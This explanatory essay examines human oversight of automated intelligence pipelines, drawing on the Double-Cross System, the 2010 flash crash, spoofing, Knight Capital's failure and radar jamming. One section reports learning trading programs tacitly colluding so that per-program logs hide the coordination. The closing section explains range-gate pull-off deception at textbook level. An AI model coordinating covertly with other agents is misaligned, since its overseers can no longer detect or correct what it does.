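# Human oversight of intelligence and counterintelligence run between machines

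## Intelligence work, deception and human oversight before automation

Intelligence is information that a government gathers and interprets, often in secret, to decide how to deal with foreign powers and other threats. Counterintelligence is the work of finding, blocking and misleading an opponent who is doing the same. For most of the history of both, people carried out nearly every step, from recruiting sources and reading intercepted letters to choosing which lies to tell. Services now hand parts of the work to pipelines, which are chains of automated steps that take in data and produce a report or an action. When two opposing services both do this, their machines may observe, mislead and answer each other at machine speed, meaning that the next step happens before a person could read and judge the last one. Whether human oversight is meaningful then depends on where a person can still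 step in, and the older, slower form of the work best shows what stepping in involved.

### The cycle and the opponent

Officials usually describe intelligence as a cycle. In the U.S. Intelligence Community's *How the IC Works*, policymakers first decide what they need to know, a step also known as tasking. Agencies then collect information by intercepting signals, taking satellite pictures, meeting human sources and searching open publications. Next comes processing, in which they decode, translate and sort the raw material. Analysts weigh the result and write an assessment, which is disseminated to the policymakers who asked for it, and their new questions restart the cycle. Evaluation is a sixth step that continues throughout. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *What is Intelligence?* has five steps and divides the middle ones differently, but the difference is minor.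 Phythian (2013), in *Understanding the Intelligence Cycle*, records the more serious complaint that the model has no room for counterintelligence or oversight. It shows a single intelligence service at work, without an opponent feeding it false material or anyone who can stop it.

Tromblay's *Beyond Spy versus Spy* describes counterintelligence as manipulating what an opponent knows, either by cutting off its information or by introducing some. The US definition comes from Executive Order 12333 and, as worded in TaoSecurity's *Defining Counterintelligence* (2018), lists "deceive" and "exploit" alongside "protect". US military doctrine, in the passage that opens the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Doctrine on Military Deception* (2006), adds that deception should lead the adversary to take, or fail to take, specific actions. By that standard, a lie that the enemy believes has still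 failed if it does not change what the enemy does, so a deceiver needs some way of seeing what the enemy does next.

Britain's Double-Cross System of the Second World War interfered with every step of the German intelligence cycle. British officers caught German spies, turned those who would cooperate, and sent reports in their names to the Abwehr, the German military intelligence service. J. C. Masterman, an Oxford don, chaired the committee that cleared those reports and wrote an internal history of the system in 1945. The published version, *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (Masterman, 1972), claimed that the British had in effect run German espionage in Britain from the fall of France until the Allied return in 1944.

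German controllers tasked their agents by questionnaire, and the questions revealed German plans. In the autumn of 1940 the Germans asked where food depots were, which suggested invasion. In the spring of 1941 they asked about rations, and in the summer about prices as well, which suggested a long blockade. An agent could also change the questions. One pressed to describe troops in East Anglia might report rumours of large movements in Scotland and offer to go and look, and the Germans seldom refused.

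At the collection step, the British could have arrested every spy, but Masterman thought control was better because a service that believes it is well supplied will not spend much effort on building a second network. The British largely left processing and analysis to the Germans. A German staff officer distrusted gossip from ministers and wanted facts from which to draw his own conclusions, so the agents sent him facts such as divisional badges, unit locations and the issue of arctic equipment to a division. German analysts assembled these into a largely imaginary picture of the Allied forces. A German map of May 1944, later captured by the Allies in Italy, showed how much of that picture they had accepted.

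The way the Abwehr disseminated reports also helped the British deception. Each Abwehr controller's prestige, and presumably his income, depended on his own agents, so he passed their reports up without close examination and defended them against doubters in Berlin. The British once deliberately made blatant mistakes in running one agent, hoping that the Germans would see through him and think better of the others, but the Germans kept trusting him.

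### How the British cleared what their agents sent

Masterman's first principle was that nothing should go to the enemy without the written approval of a competent authority. His example is a question about the aerodrome at Northolt. The agent, or someone standing in for him, visited the aerodrome, taking as much care for his own safety as a real spy would, so that the report held only what a spy could have learned. B.I.a, the section of the security service MI5 that ran the agents, turned the report into a message and submitted it to the Air Ministry, which might well strike out three-quarters. The section then invented material to fill the gap. This material also needed approval before the message went out by wireless, in secret ink or by hand in a neutral country.

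True items needed as much care as false ones. The enemy would believe an important lie only from an agent with a long record of accurate reports, and every accurate report gave something away. Each release therefore had to be judged by weighing its probable gain against the harm it could do. MI5 could not do that alone, since it had no authority to decide, for example, whether to tell the Germans where an aircraft factory stood. The W. Board had the power to approve releases. Its members were the three service directors of intelligence, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6 and a senior MI5 officer, and Sir Findlater Stewart joined them to clear civilian matters. They acted through representatives on the Twenty Committee, named after the Roman numeral XX, a double cross. The Committee met every week from 2 January 1941 to 10 May 1945, 226 times in all. Below it were the case officers,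 usually about five, who had to know an agent's invented life as thoroughly as his real one.

The British could see the effect of their false messages to an unusual degree. In 1972 Masterman still referred only to "secret sources" that showed the reports reaching Berlin and being believed there. Those sources were decrypted German messages. *A Pioneering Experiment* (2014), in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, says that MI5 and MI6 used the decrypts, known as ULTRA, to identify German agents in Britain. The double agents had helped the codebreakers. According to HistoryNet, the radio contacts of an early agent, code-named Snow, revealed the frequencies, times and message headings that the Abwehr used, and by April 1940 codebreakers at Bletchley Park were beginning to read its simpler ciphers. The British also used German payments to the agents, some £85,000 over the war, as a rough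 measure of how far the Germans trusted each one.

This cycle, from message to evidence of its effect, could take as little as two days. On 9 June 1944, three days after the Normandy landings, the agent Garbo reported that 75 divisions had been in Britain on the day of the invasion, though the true number was about 50. He added that an army group in the south-east, much of it fictitious, had taken no part, and concluded that the main assault was still to come in the Pas de Calais. On 11 June Berlin told its Madrid station that all of the past week's reports from Garbo's network had proved correct and were especially valuable. By Masterman's account, some seven German divisions that might have gone to Normandy stayed near the Pas de Calais for two weeks.

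Those two days depended on years of preparation, and other turns were far slower. When the first flying bombs fell on London in June 1944, most landed two or three miles short of Trafalgar Square. The Chiefs of Staff wanted the agents to report more hits in the north and west of the city than there had been, so that the Germans would shorten the range further and the bombs would fall on less crowded districts. The Cabinet refused because it "would be a serious matter to assume any direct degree of responsibility" for the areas that would then suffer. The Chiefs asked again and received grudging permission only in mid-August, about two months into the attack. Feedback could also be slow. In 1941 the British forged papers to draw German bombers from towns to airfields, but they learned that the Germans had taken the papers at face value only when they captured the German Air Ministry's files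 in 1945.

Masterman was judging his own committee, and he conceded that double agents were only one channel of the deception and that nobody could measure their relative importance until historians had gone through the German records. He also admitted a failure that happened even though the reviewers had the right document and plenty of time. In August 1941 the Germans sent the agent known as Tricycle to the United States with a list of questions. A third of the list was about Hawaii, including the docks, fuel stores and workshops at Pearl Harbor. The Twenty Committee heard the list read out, and the FBI had a copy. The attack came more than three months later. Masterman thought that he and his colleagues should have pressed the list's meaning on the Americans but had held back for fear of a snub.

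### Review points and what they are for

A review point is a stage before, during or after a pipeline's run when a person can examine what the pipeline does and change the outcome. Being able to change the outcome is the harder condition to meet. An officer who reads a log after the damage has spread can prevent a repetition, but the log came too late to serve as a review point for the damage already done.

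Writers on automated systems distinguish three positions for a human overseer. A person *in the loop* approves each action, as the Air Ministry did with the Northolt report. A person *on the loop* watches and can intervene. A British wireless operator who monitored a captured spy's transmissions was roughly in this position, since he could break off one that went wrong. A person *over the loop* sets the limits and checks overall results. The W. Board moved towards this role as it gained confidence in the Twenty Committee and left it more freedom. Someone who authorises an action envelope, the set of actions a machine may take within limits without further approval, is also over the loop.

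One person can be in the loop for one part of a pipeline but not for another. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, separate prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. Suppose a program classifies a radio signal as hostile and recommends jamming it, and an officer presses the button to do so. The officer is in the loop for the jamming, but there may be nobody in the loop for the classification. The officer is likely to approve whatever the program found because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

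Oversight also serves at least four purposes, and an arrangement that suits one of them can be useless for another.

*Catching errors* requires someone who knows the subject and sees the output before it takes effect, or at least while the effect is still reversible. To keep errors reversible, Masterman's officers had a rule never to take an irrevocable step with an agent if they could avoid it, because a case that looked finished usually became active again.

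*Keeping to the law* allows more time for human oversight. The U.S. Intelligence Community lists two congressional committees, a surveillance court and the inspectors general among its overseers, and much of their work is authorising activities beforehand or auditing them afterwards. Deception has its own legal limits, since the laws of war forbid perfidy, such as a false surrender meant to lure an enemy into a trap.

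*Preventing escalation* is a different problem, because each message or countermeasure can be accurate and lawful while the exchange as a whole drives both sides towards an outcome neither wants. A reviewer who sees only individual outputs from one side will miss this. The Double-Cross System offers little guidance here, because its two sides were already fighting a total war.

*Assigning responsibility* means that some identifiable person answers for the result. The Cabinet had difficulty with the flying-bomb plan because ministers did not want to be the people who had chosen where the bombs fell, although nobody had shown that the plan would fail. Masterman admits that questions of responsibility within the system "were never properly decided", and the arrangement worked because its members trusted one another and shared an aim. Trust and a shared aim are a weak basis for running a pipeline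 that several agencies and a contractor have built together.

### The arithmetic of review

The British could put a person in the loop because the volume was small. At the start of 1944 they had about twenty channels to the Germans, nine of them by wireless, and Masterman advised against giving any officer more than two major cases at a time.

A pipeline might instead produce 10,000 outputs a day. At three minutes each, reviewing them would take 500 hours, or 63 people working eight-hour shifts. If the pipeline runs all week and each person works five days, the service needs 88 reviewers before allowing for leave. A large agency could hire that many, but three minutes is not long for a judgement like the Northolt one, where the reviewer has to know both the source and the aerodrome.

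Reading only a sample of outputs saves time but gives up most of the protection. A team that reads one output in a hundred, chosen at random, needs only five hours a day, but any given bad output has a 99 per cent chance of passing unread. The pipeline would have to produce 69 bad outputs before the team had an even chance of seeing one. That may be enough to detect a persistent fault, but it gives little protection against an opponent who needs only one false report to get through on the right day. Letting another program choose which outputs people read works better only as long as the opponent cannot fool that program too.

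Adding reviewers will not solve the problem of delay. Doubling their number doubles how much they can read in a day, but each review still takes three minutes. If the pipeline acts within a second of producing an output, the review finishes 179 seconds too late. If the other side's machine responds at the same pace, with one move every second, the two will have made about 180 moves by the time the first reviewer has assessed the first one. The pipeline can wait for approval, but this slows it to human speed and may give the opponent the advantage. Otherwise, the person has to act either before the run, by setting limits, or afterwards, on whatever is still reversible.

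### What is public and what is inference

Nobody has publicly documented a fully automated contest between two intelligence services, but there are public records of its parts. These include trading programs that reacted to one another until a market broke down, radars and jammers that adapt to each other, automated cyber defence, intrusions that AI agents largely carried out themselves, and decoys meant to mislead such agents. For analysis, authors at the CIA have published a plan to replace the stepwise intelligence cycle with a continuous one.

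The public evidence on human espionage is thinner. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026), a former CIA case officer now at the RAND Corporation, describes what the technology permits and what services ought to do, but states that the article makes few claims about current operations. Cameras and facial recognition could flag a possible handover between an officer and a passer-by and immediately put the passer-by under surveillance, without human intervention. A source could use a language model to invent intelligence for sale, and a service could use another model to test whether the source is lying. One such system was 98 per cent accurate in the laboratory, though Mulligan expects lower accuracy in the field. In something close to a two-sided contest, an officer might plan a route with the same software that the local security service uses to predict it. Mulligan suggests breaking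 that stalemate by adding idiosyncratic human judgement to the plan.

The claim that two services have already joined such parts into pipelines that deceive each other without a person in between is therefore an inference from the existence of the parts and the advantage of answering first. Secrecy would hide such a contest if it existed, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence against it. The Double-Cross System gives a better reason for doubt, because its most valuable deceptions depended on reputations that took years to build and that one careless message could have destroyed. A service with an asset like that has good reason to keep a human in the loop, even if that slows it down. It has much less reason to do so for a jammer or a network sensor, where the false signal has to work only once and for a moment.

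## Automated trading failures in 2010 and 2012

Financial markets offer the fullest public record of rival programs acting on each other at machine speed. A trading program has little information beyond the prices and quantities that other traders offer, and some traders deliberately post false offers. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, many firms' programs drove US share prices down and back up within about half an hour. On 1 August 2012, the brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because one of its own programs was faulty. Regulators were able to reconstruct both events almost step by step, so it is possible to ask when a person could still have changed the outcome.

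### The crash of 6 May 2010

The crash started in the E-mini, a futures contract then worth about $50,000, whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The E-mini trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), entirely by computer, and its price tends to move slightly before the prices of the shares in the index. In September 2010, the staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US shares, published a joint account of the day. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote its central passages and also analyze the exchange's records of individual trades. Their study is not wholly independent of the joint account, since Kirilenko had worked at the CFTC and the regulators drew on an early draft of the study.

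Prices had been falling all day and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. New York time a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it owned. The program aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the market's total volume in the previous minute. It took no account of price or of how long the sale should last.

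Gensler (2010), then chairman of the CFTC, told the Senate that month that investors picked such a program from a drop-down menu, set values such as its maximum share of total trading volume, and clicked "OK". The program then sent its orders without human intervention, so the seller's best chance to review the sale was when choosing the settings. The sale on 6 May took about 20 minutes. According to the joint account, the same company had once taken more than five hours to sell a similar quantity, using a mixture of manual trading and programs that did take account of price and time.

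A selling limit based on volume can rise without any new buyers, because volume also increases when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. Suppose the program sells 1,000 contracts in a minute and each changes hands twelve times within that minute. Those trades alone produce a volume of 12,000. At 9 per cent of that volume, the program would sell 1,080 contracts in the next minute, speeding up because of its own earlier sales.

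For the first nine minutes the market absorbed the selling. Some of the buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and seldom hold a position for long. Others were arbitrageurs, who bought E-minis and at once sold the matching shares, or a fund holding them, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market. At about 2:41 the high-frequency traders began to sell what they had accumulated, and prices fell steeply. With few outside buyers left, the programs resold contracts to each other. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, nearly half of all trading, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. Regulators called this a "hot-potato" effect, and the selling program counted these trades as additional volume.

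By 2:45:28 the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. At that moment the CME's software paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose, and by 3:08 it was nearly back to its level before the fall.

The CME's software triggered the pause without a person ordering it. Many traders leave stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level, and each sale can push the price down far enough to set off the next. The software looked for such chains and stopped all executions if carrying out the waiting orders would have moved the E-mini's price by more than six index points, or roughly half a per cent. A rule that automatically pauses a system when a measured quantity crosses a threshold is called a circuit breaker. During the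 pause traders could still enter, change and withdraw orders, and the market reopened with an auction like the one held each morning. Five seconds was far too short for anyone to work out what was happening, but it gave programs ample time to place new offers to buy without the price moving in the meantime.

The pause covered only the E-mini. Shares and exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of shares that trade like a single share, were on other exchanges, and many kept falling after the E-mini began to recover. Many trading firms had their own safeguards that stopped their programs when prices looked abnormal, so that staff could check whether the data were wrong. This was prudent for each firm, but when many stopped at once, hardly anyone was left to buy. Sell orders then met stub quotes, which are prices far from market value that some dealers posted only because they had a duty to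 quote something. Accenture's shares fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. Apple's shares briefly traded at almost $100,000.

Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 level. The exchanges and the industry's self-regulator cancelled these trades after the market closed, under a rule on "clearly erroneous" trades, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Sales at 50 per cent below the earlier price were not cancelled, and those sellers got nothing back. The SEC initially counted 286 affected securities, a significant share of them exchange-traded funds.

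It is uncertain whether the five-second pause caused the recovery, although the timing suggests it did. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) found that public reports of trades in a large fund tracking the S&P 500 began to arrive late at about the time the crash started. The delay grew steadily to 90 seconds, at which point the rules required the reports to be labelled as late. The recovery began immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they could not trust the prices on their screens, and returned when the labels showed which prices to ignore. But frantic trading may equally have caused the delays. *The Flash Crash* calls the finding preliminary and allows that the pause may have been necessary for the recovery but not sufficient.

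### What the high-frequency traders did

After the crash, the public was angry mainly at high-frequency trading. Kirilenko and his co-authors had unusually good evidence about it because they had exchange records identifying the account on each side of every E-mini trade. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how their owners had traded over the three days before the crash. They classed sixteen accounts as high-frequency traders, the most active of those that bought and sold all day without building up large positions. These sixteen made up about 34 per cent of volume on those three days and 29 per cent on the day of the crash.

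The sixteen high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts combined, either on ordinary days or on 6 May. Slower market makers, who also act as intermediaries between buyers and sellers, never held more than 1,500. In the minutes before the crash, investors selling for longer-term reasons wanted to sell about 30,000 more contracts than the corresponding buyers wanted to buy. The intermediaries could not absorb an imbalance that large and had never traded as if they could. Second by second, the high-frequency traders' buying and selling had the same statistical relation to price changes during the crash as on the three days before it, while the market makers' pattern changed.

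In a version of the paper dated 2014, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded more harshly that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but did contribute to it. When a price was about to move, their programs tended to take the last contracts on offer at the old price, which left slower traders with a worse one. On a calm day this speeds up a price change by a few milliseconds. On 6 May, shortly before the pause, the same traders rapidly sold about 2,000 contracts while the price dropped further. The published version keeps these facts but is more reserved about blame. The two versions are compatible because a trading pattern that is harmless in a balanced market can hasten a fall when nearly everyone is selling.

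A supervisor who compared one firm's program on 6 May with its behaviour on 5 May might have found nothing to report, because the pattern had not changed. The best warning was the shrinking number of offers to buy across the whole market, for which no single firm was responsible.

Speed alone does not explain the crash either. Aldrich and his co-authors compared it with 9 August 2011, when the CME handled a record number of messages. Prices that afternoon followed a similar path, but without the sudden plunge. In their simulation, the chance of a crash depends on the ratio of fast traders taking up offers to slower investors who trade on what they think shares are worth, because little keeps the price stable once the slower investors leave.

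### Spoofing and Navinder Sarao

The programs of 6 May misled one another by accident, but traders can also mislead others deliberately by spoofing, which means placing orders they intend to cancel. Many programs use the order book, the list of unfilled offers to buy and sell, to predict where the price will go next. A large quantity on offer just above the current price suggests that the price will fall, so other traders may sell or lower their bids. The spoofer then buys at the lower price and cancels the false offers. Congress banned spoofing by name in July 2010.

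Navinder Sarao, who traded E-mini futures from London, pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing, which is placing orders with the intent to cancel them before they are filled. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016) describes his methods. One program placed a block of typically five sell orders at successive prices, the nearest usually at least two price steps above the lowest offer in the market. When the lowest offer moved, the program moved the block with it, typically in less than half a second, so buyers hardly ever reached the false orders. A second program handled orders placed closer to the market price. Orders at the same price are filled in order of arrival, so whenever another trader joined the line behind Sarao, the program added one contract to his order, which sent it to the back. He also entered orders by hand for 2,000 contracts, the largest size the exchange allowed,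 and cancelled most of them within two seconds.

Sarao started and stopped each program with a mouse click. While it ran, the software adjusted his deceptive orders as the market changed, faster than he could have done himself. Unlike the Double-Cross agents, Sarao needed no reputation, because the exchange shows the size and price of an order but not who placed it. He could also see at once whether the deception had worked, because prices are public. The risk was that someone would accept one of his offers, which were binding until cancelled. A sudden jump in price could have made him sell contracts he never meant to sell.

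He switched on the first program some 3,650 times over about four years and made at least $9.7 million with it, or about $2,650 each time. The smallest possible price change was worth $12.50 per contract, so he could make that amount by gaining one such step on a little over 200 contracts. Profits like these are good evidence that false orders could move the price slightly, but little evidence about whether such orders could bring a market down.

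When the CFTC (2015) charged Sarao, almost five years after the crash, it alleged that his conduct had contributed to the market conditions that led to it. The accompanying criminal complaint, printed in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case*, cited an imbalance in the order book, with more than twice as many offers to sell as to buy by early afternoon. Sarao had used the first program about 14 times on 6 May, and its orders made up over 20 per cent of the sell side on average while it was running. In the settlement announced in the CFTC's *Release Number 7480-16*, he admitted the allegations and accepted that he had manipulated the price on at least 12 days, including 6 May.

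Aldrich and his co-authors, writing before the guilty plea, thought it "highly unlikely" that Sarao could have caused the crash. They had the complete order book to the millisecond, including cancelled orders, whereas Kirilenko and his co-authors had records only of completed trades, which don't show a spoofer's false orders. The full data did show a growing excess of sell orders far from the current price, consistent with the government's description. But they tested several days of data and found almost no link between such distant imbalances and later prices. They thought the day's unsettled market and the Waddell & Reed sale were enough to explain the crash. They could not rule out that some programs responded to orders deep in the book by pulling back, since nobody outside the firms knew how those programs worked.

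Their test is more persuasive evidence on this point than Sarao's admission. The admission establishes what he did, but he could not have known how thousands of other traders' programs had responded, and as a defendant facing 22 counts he had good reason to agree to the government's account. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that the judge sentenced him in January 2020 to a year of home detention, partly because of what prosecutors called "extraordinary cooperation" in identifying other cheats. He had already spent four months in a London jail.

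Attribution, or establishing who is behind a deception, thus took years even though the market kept a record of every order. Questioning Sarao did not speed it up. In May 2014 he told British regulators that he only "rarely" placed orders that moved with the market, although he had placed nearly 20,000 of them by then.

### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, suffered its 2012 loss without being misled by an opponent. The SEC's October 2013 order against the firm traces the loss to old code, a missed server and warnings that nobody was expected to read.

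Knight used a program to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In July 2012 Knight prepared the program for a new scheme for small investors' orders at the New York Stock Exchange. To activate the new code, the developers reused a flag, an on-off setting in each order. The flag had previously activated a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg used a counter to determine when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 the developers moved the counter to another part of the program, which meant that Power Peg would send orders without end if it was switched on again, and they did not retest it after the move.

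Starting on 27 July 2012, a technician copied the new code to Knight's eight servers in stages but missed one. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written rule requiring a check.

At 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system began emailing a group of Knight's staff. The emails mentioned the order program and contained the error "Power Peg disabled". The system had sent 97 of them by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived. This was the day's best opportunity for human review, because staff had the relevant information and almost an hour and a half to act before the damaging orders left the firm. They missed it because nobody was responsible for reading the emails.

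When trading began, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg. Over about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders set off the fault, and Knight sent millions of orders to the market in response. These led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 a second. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of others it did not own.

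Knight's staff noticed almost immediately that a huge position was building up in one of the firm's accounts. The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to any system that could stop orders. The screen staff used to monitor positions did not display limits or raise an alarm, so staff had to remember the limits themselves. Under heavy trading, the screen also lagged and showed wrong totals. Staff were on the loop, but they had no written procedure for such a case, and they searched for the fault while the program was still trading.

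Knight Capital's staff reasonably suspected the new code, since it had gone live that morning, and removed it from the seven servers where it was working. But the old code was still on those servers, and customers' orders were still arriving with the flag that activated it, so all eight servers were now running Power Peg instead of just one.

Knight's staff had tried to undo a change before they knew the cause of the problem. They first needed a kill switch, a control that lets a person stop an automated system at once. Cutting the connection to the exchanges would not have required a diagnosis. Designers of military cyber defence want an undo function as well as a kill switch, but undoing a change helps only if the earlier state was safe, and at Knight it was not. The exchanges cancelled trades only in the six stocks whose prices had moved the most. Knight needed a rescue by outside investors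 within days and merged with a competitor the following year.

### Price bands, pauses and limits before an order leaves

After the flash crash, regulators first put circuit breakers on individual shares. Under a trial that began in 2010, trading in any S&P 500 stock stopped for five minutes if its price moved by 10 per cent or more within five minutes, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. The SEC also approved rules ending stub quotes. Price bands replaced the trial from 2013. For most large stocks, trades must stay within 5 per cent of the average price over the last five minutes. If quotes stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes on every exchange. The bands act as an action envelope for the whole market, because they prevent extreme trades and so leave fewer to cancel afterwards.

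From 2011 the SEC also required brokers with direct access to an exchange to block orders that would exceed set credit or capital limits, and to reject plainly wrong ones, before they left the firm. The rule had been in force for a year when Knight made its loss. Knight ran some checks at earlier stages, but had none at the last step to compare outgoing orders with incoming ones. Even a crude comparison would have been enough, because 212 incoming orders had produced millions of outgoing ones. Knight paid $12 million in the first case the SEC brought under the rule.

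The CFTC took a looser approach to futures markets. In its *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments* (2013), it set out to catalogue firms' existing safeguards and asked whether more were needed. It later proposed detailed requirements, but withdrew them in 2020 and adopted general principles for the exchanges instead.

The 2014 version of the paper by Kirilenko and his co-authors had recommended wider use of short pauses, each followed by an orderly reopening. Trading on 24 August 2015 showed how much depends on the reopening. Share prices fell sharply at the start of trading after heavy losses in China. Many stocks on the New York Stock Exchange opened late, partly because large price gaps required floor staff to set the opening price by hand. Others opened, hit the edge of their price band and paused. SEC staff later counted 1,278 pauses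 that day in 471 stocks and exchange-traded funds.

The funds were affected most. Dealers keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. When some of those shares are not trading, dealers can neither work out what the fund is worth nor sell the shares as a hedge, so dealers withdrew. Several large funds lost a third of their price or more within minutes, although the shares they held had fallen far less. If a fund reopened too low, its new price band was set around the wrong price, and its recovery could reach the upper limit and trigger another pause. Each pause followed the rules, but the designers had not allowed enough for the use of one security's price in trading another. The exchanges have since changed the reopening procedure so that other exchanges wait for an auction on the stock's main exchange.

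The same difficulty would arise in an intelligence pipeline if a safeguard stopped one source while the steps that depend on it kept running. The analysis program would have to treat the gap as missing data. If it treated the gap as a sign that nothing was happening, the safeguard would have caused a false report.

### Programs that learn to trade

The programs of 2010 and 2012 followed rules that people had written. Newer programs can learn their own, so they might settle into a joint pattern that nobody chose. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) describes a simulated market in which several programs, all with private information about an asset's value, learned by trial and error how aggressively to trade on it. Although the programs could not communicate and had no instruction to cooperate, they learned to trade less aggressively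 than they would have in competition, and all earned higher profits as a result.

This happened in two ways. In some markets, the programs learned something like a threat, in which each held back as long as the price suggested that the others were doing so and traded aggressively for a while if it did not. In others, the programs shared a flaw in how they learned. A program that lost money on an aggressive trade through bad luck rated that strategy lower and rarely tried it again, so it never learned that the strategy would have been profitable on average. As a result, all the programs traded too cautiously.

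The result exposes a weakness in one common form of oversight, although it comes from simple programs in an artificial market and does not show that real trading firms' systems collude. An investigator of a human cartel looks for messages, meetings or an agreement, but here there would be none. Each program's log would contain only its own orders and the profits that followed. An investigator could detect the coordination by comparing the outcome for the whole market with what competition should have produced.

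### Where the analogy with intelligence fails

Two intelligence services whose machines mislead each other would operate as fast as these markets and would also depend on signals that an opponent can fake. They would lack most of what allowed people to stop the trading failures and later understand them.

All E-minis trade on the CME, so when it paused the contract, every buyer and seller stopped at the same instant and nobody gained an advantage. Shares already traded on many exchanges in 2010, and the damage there was worse and lasted longer. An intelligence contest has no common venue that anyone could close. If one service pauses its program, its opponent's keeps running, so only the cautious service is put at a disadvantage.

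The exchanges also stamped their messages with GPS time, which let Aldrich and his co-authors order events in Chicago and New Jersey to the millisecond. Without a common clock, it is hard to say which program reacted to which. Two intelligence services would each have at best their own logs, which would record what the opponent had chosen to show.

Sarao could be charged only because a regulator with authority over every participant could demand the account names behind anonymous orders. No one has that authority over two hostile governments, whose intelligence services are meant to deceive each other. Even in finance, access to data can be limited. Kirilenko and his co-authors report that after their first results appeared, the CFTC closed the relevant data to academic researchers.

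The most important difference between trading and intelligence for oversight is that exchanges can cancel trades, because both parties are known and the money can be returned. Some intelligence actions can also be reversed, such as blocking a network address. But a service cannot take back a secret it has given away, and if it breaks with a good source because of a false report, correcting the report will not bring the source back.

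Knight's case applies to intelligence work better than the flash crash does, because the missing safeguards were all within one firm. An intelligence service could compare what leaves its pipeline with what went in, have a second person check each change, and give someone the authority to cut the connection, all without the opponent's agreement. Automatic pauses need more care. The E-mini's breaker tripped during an accident, but an opponent who learned a service's threshold could choose when to cross it, using a flood of easily made false alarms to blind the service.

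## Radar and jammers that deceive each other without a human

Electronic warfare is the military contest over radio signals, including radar. It is the oldest working example of machines that observe and mislead each other without a person handling each signal. Near the end of the Second World War, Allied equipment could make a German Würzburg radar point to one side of the aircraft it was tracking. A modern jammer responds to a radar pulse almost instantly, so people make most of their decisions beforehand, when they program the equipment, or afterwards, when they study what it recorded.

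### False echoes and the range gate

A radar finds an object's distance by sending out a short pulse of radio waves and timing the echo. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, about 300 metres per microsecond (a millionth of a second). Because the pulse has to go out and come back, the distance is the speed of light times the delay, divided by two. An echo that arrives 400 microseconds after the pulse left comes from an object 60 kilometres away.

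Once a radar is tracking one aircraft, it processes only the signals that arrive in a brief window, called the range gate, around the time the next echo should arrive. It then re-centres the window on the strongest signal in it. This keeps out echoes from other aircraft, but it also lets whoever supplies the strongest signal in the window control where the window moves next.

The crudest way to jam a radar is to drown the aircraft's echo in noise. *Active Deception*, a U.S. Air Force Academy course reading, explains that noise reveals the jammer's direction and stops working once the aircraft is close enough for its real echo to show through. A false echo is often better for the jammer because the radar keeps tracking and its display shows no sign of a problem.

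The false echo must closely copy the radar's own pulse to be convincing. Radars pick faint echoes out of the background by comparing what they receive with the waveform they sent, so a crude imitation matches poorly. A jammer with digital radio frequency memory converts the incoming pulse into numbers, stores them and transmits a nearly perfect copy. Its software can delay the copy, strengthen it, shift its frequency to imitate a different speed, or send it many times to fill the screen with nonexistent aircraft.

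If the jammer adds a delay Δt, the apparent distance grows by

ΔR = c × Δt / 2

where c is the speed of light. One extra microsecond adds 150 metres, and 20 microseconds add three kilometres.

The jammer has to lead the range gate to a point three kilometres behind the aircraft, because the radar would ignore a false echo that first appeared there, outside the gate. This manoeuvre is called range-gate pull-off, and Annulli's *Range Gate Pull-Off (RangeDeception)* describes it as the most used deception technique.

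The jammer first returns its copy stronger than the real echo and with almost no added delay, so the two overlap. The gate centres on the copy, and the measured distance hardly changes. Then the jammer gradually lengthens the delay. To make the false aircraft move away from the real one at 300 metres a second, it adds two microseconds of delay every second. If the radar sends 1,000 pulses a second, each copy is only two nanoseconds later than the one before, so the false track moves as smoothly as a real aircraft would. After ten seconds the gate is three kilometres from the aircraft, and the jammer switches off. The radar finds nothing in its gate, follows the false track's last course for a while, and then has to search again.

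A radar can keep tracking an aircraft despite a jammer's false echoes by following the front edge of the signal instead of its strongest part. The real echo normally arrives first, because the jammer cannot answer a pulse before receiving it. If the radar sends identical pulses at regular intervals, however, the jammer can transmit a stored copy of the last pulse just ahead of the next echo. The radar can respond by changing its waveform from pulse to pulse, so that the stored copy no longer matches.

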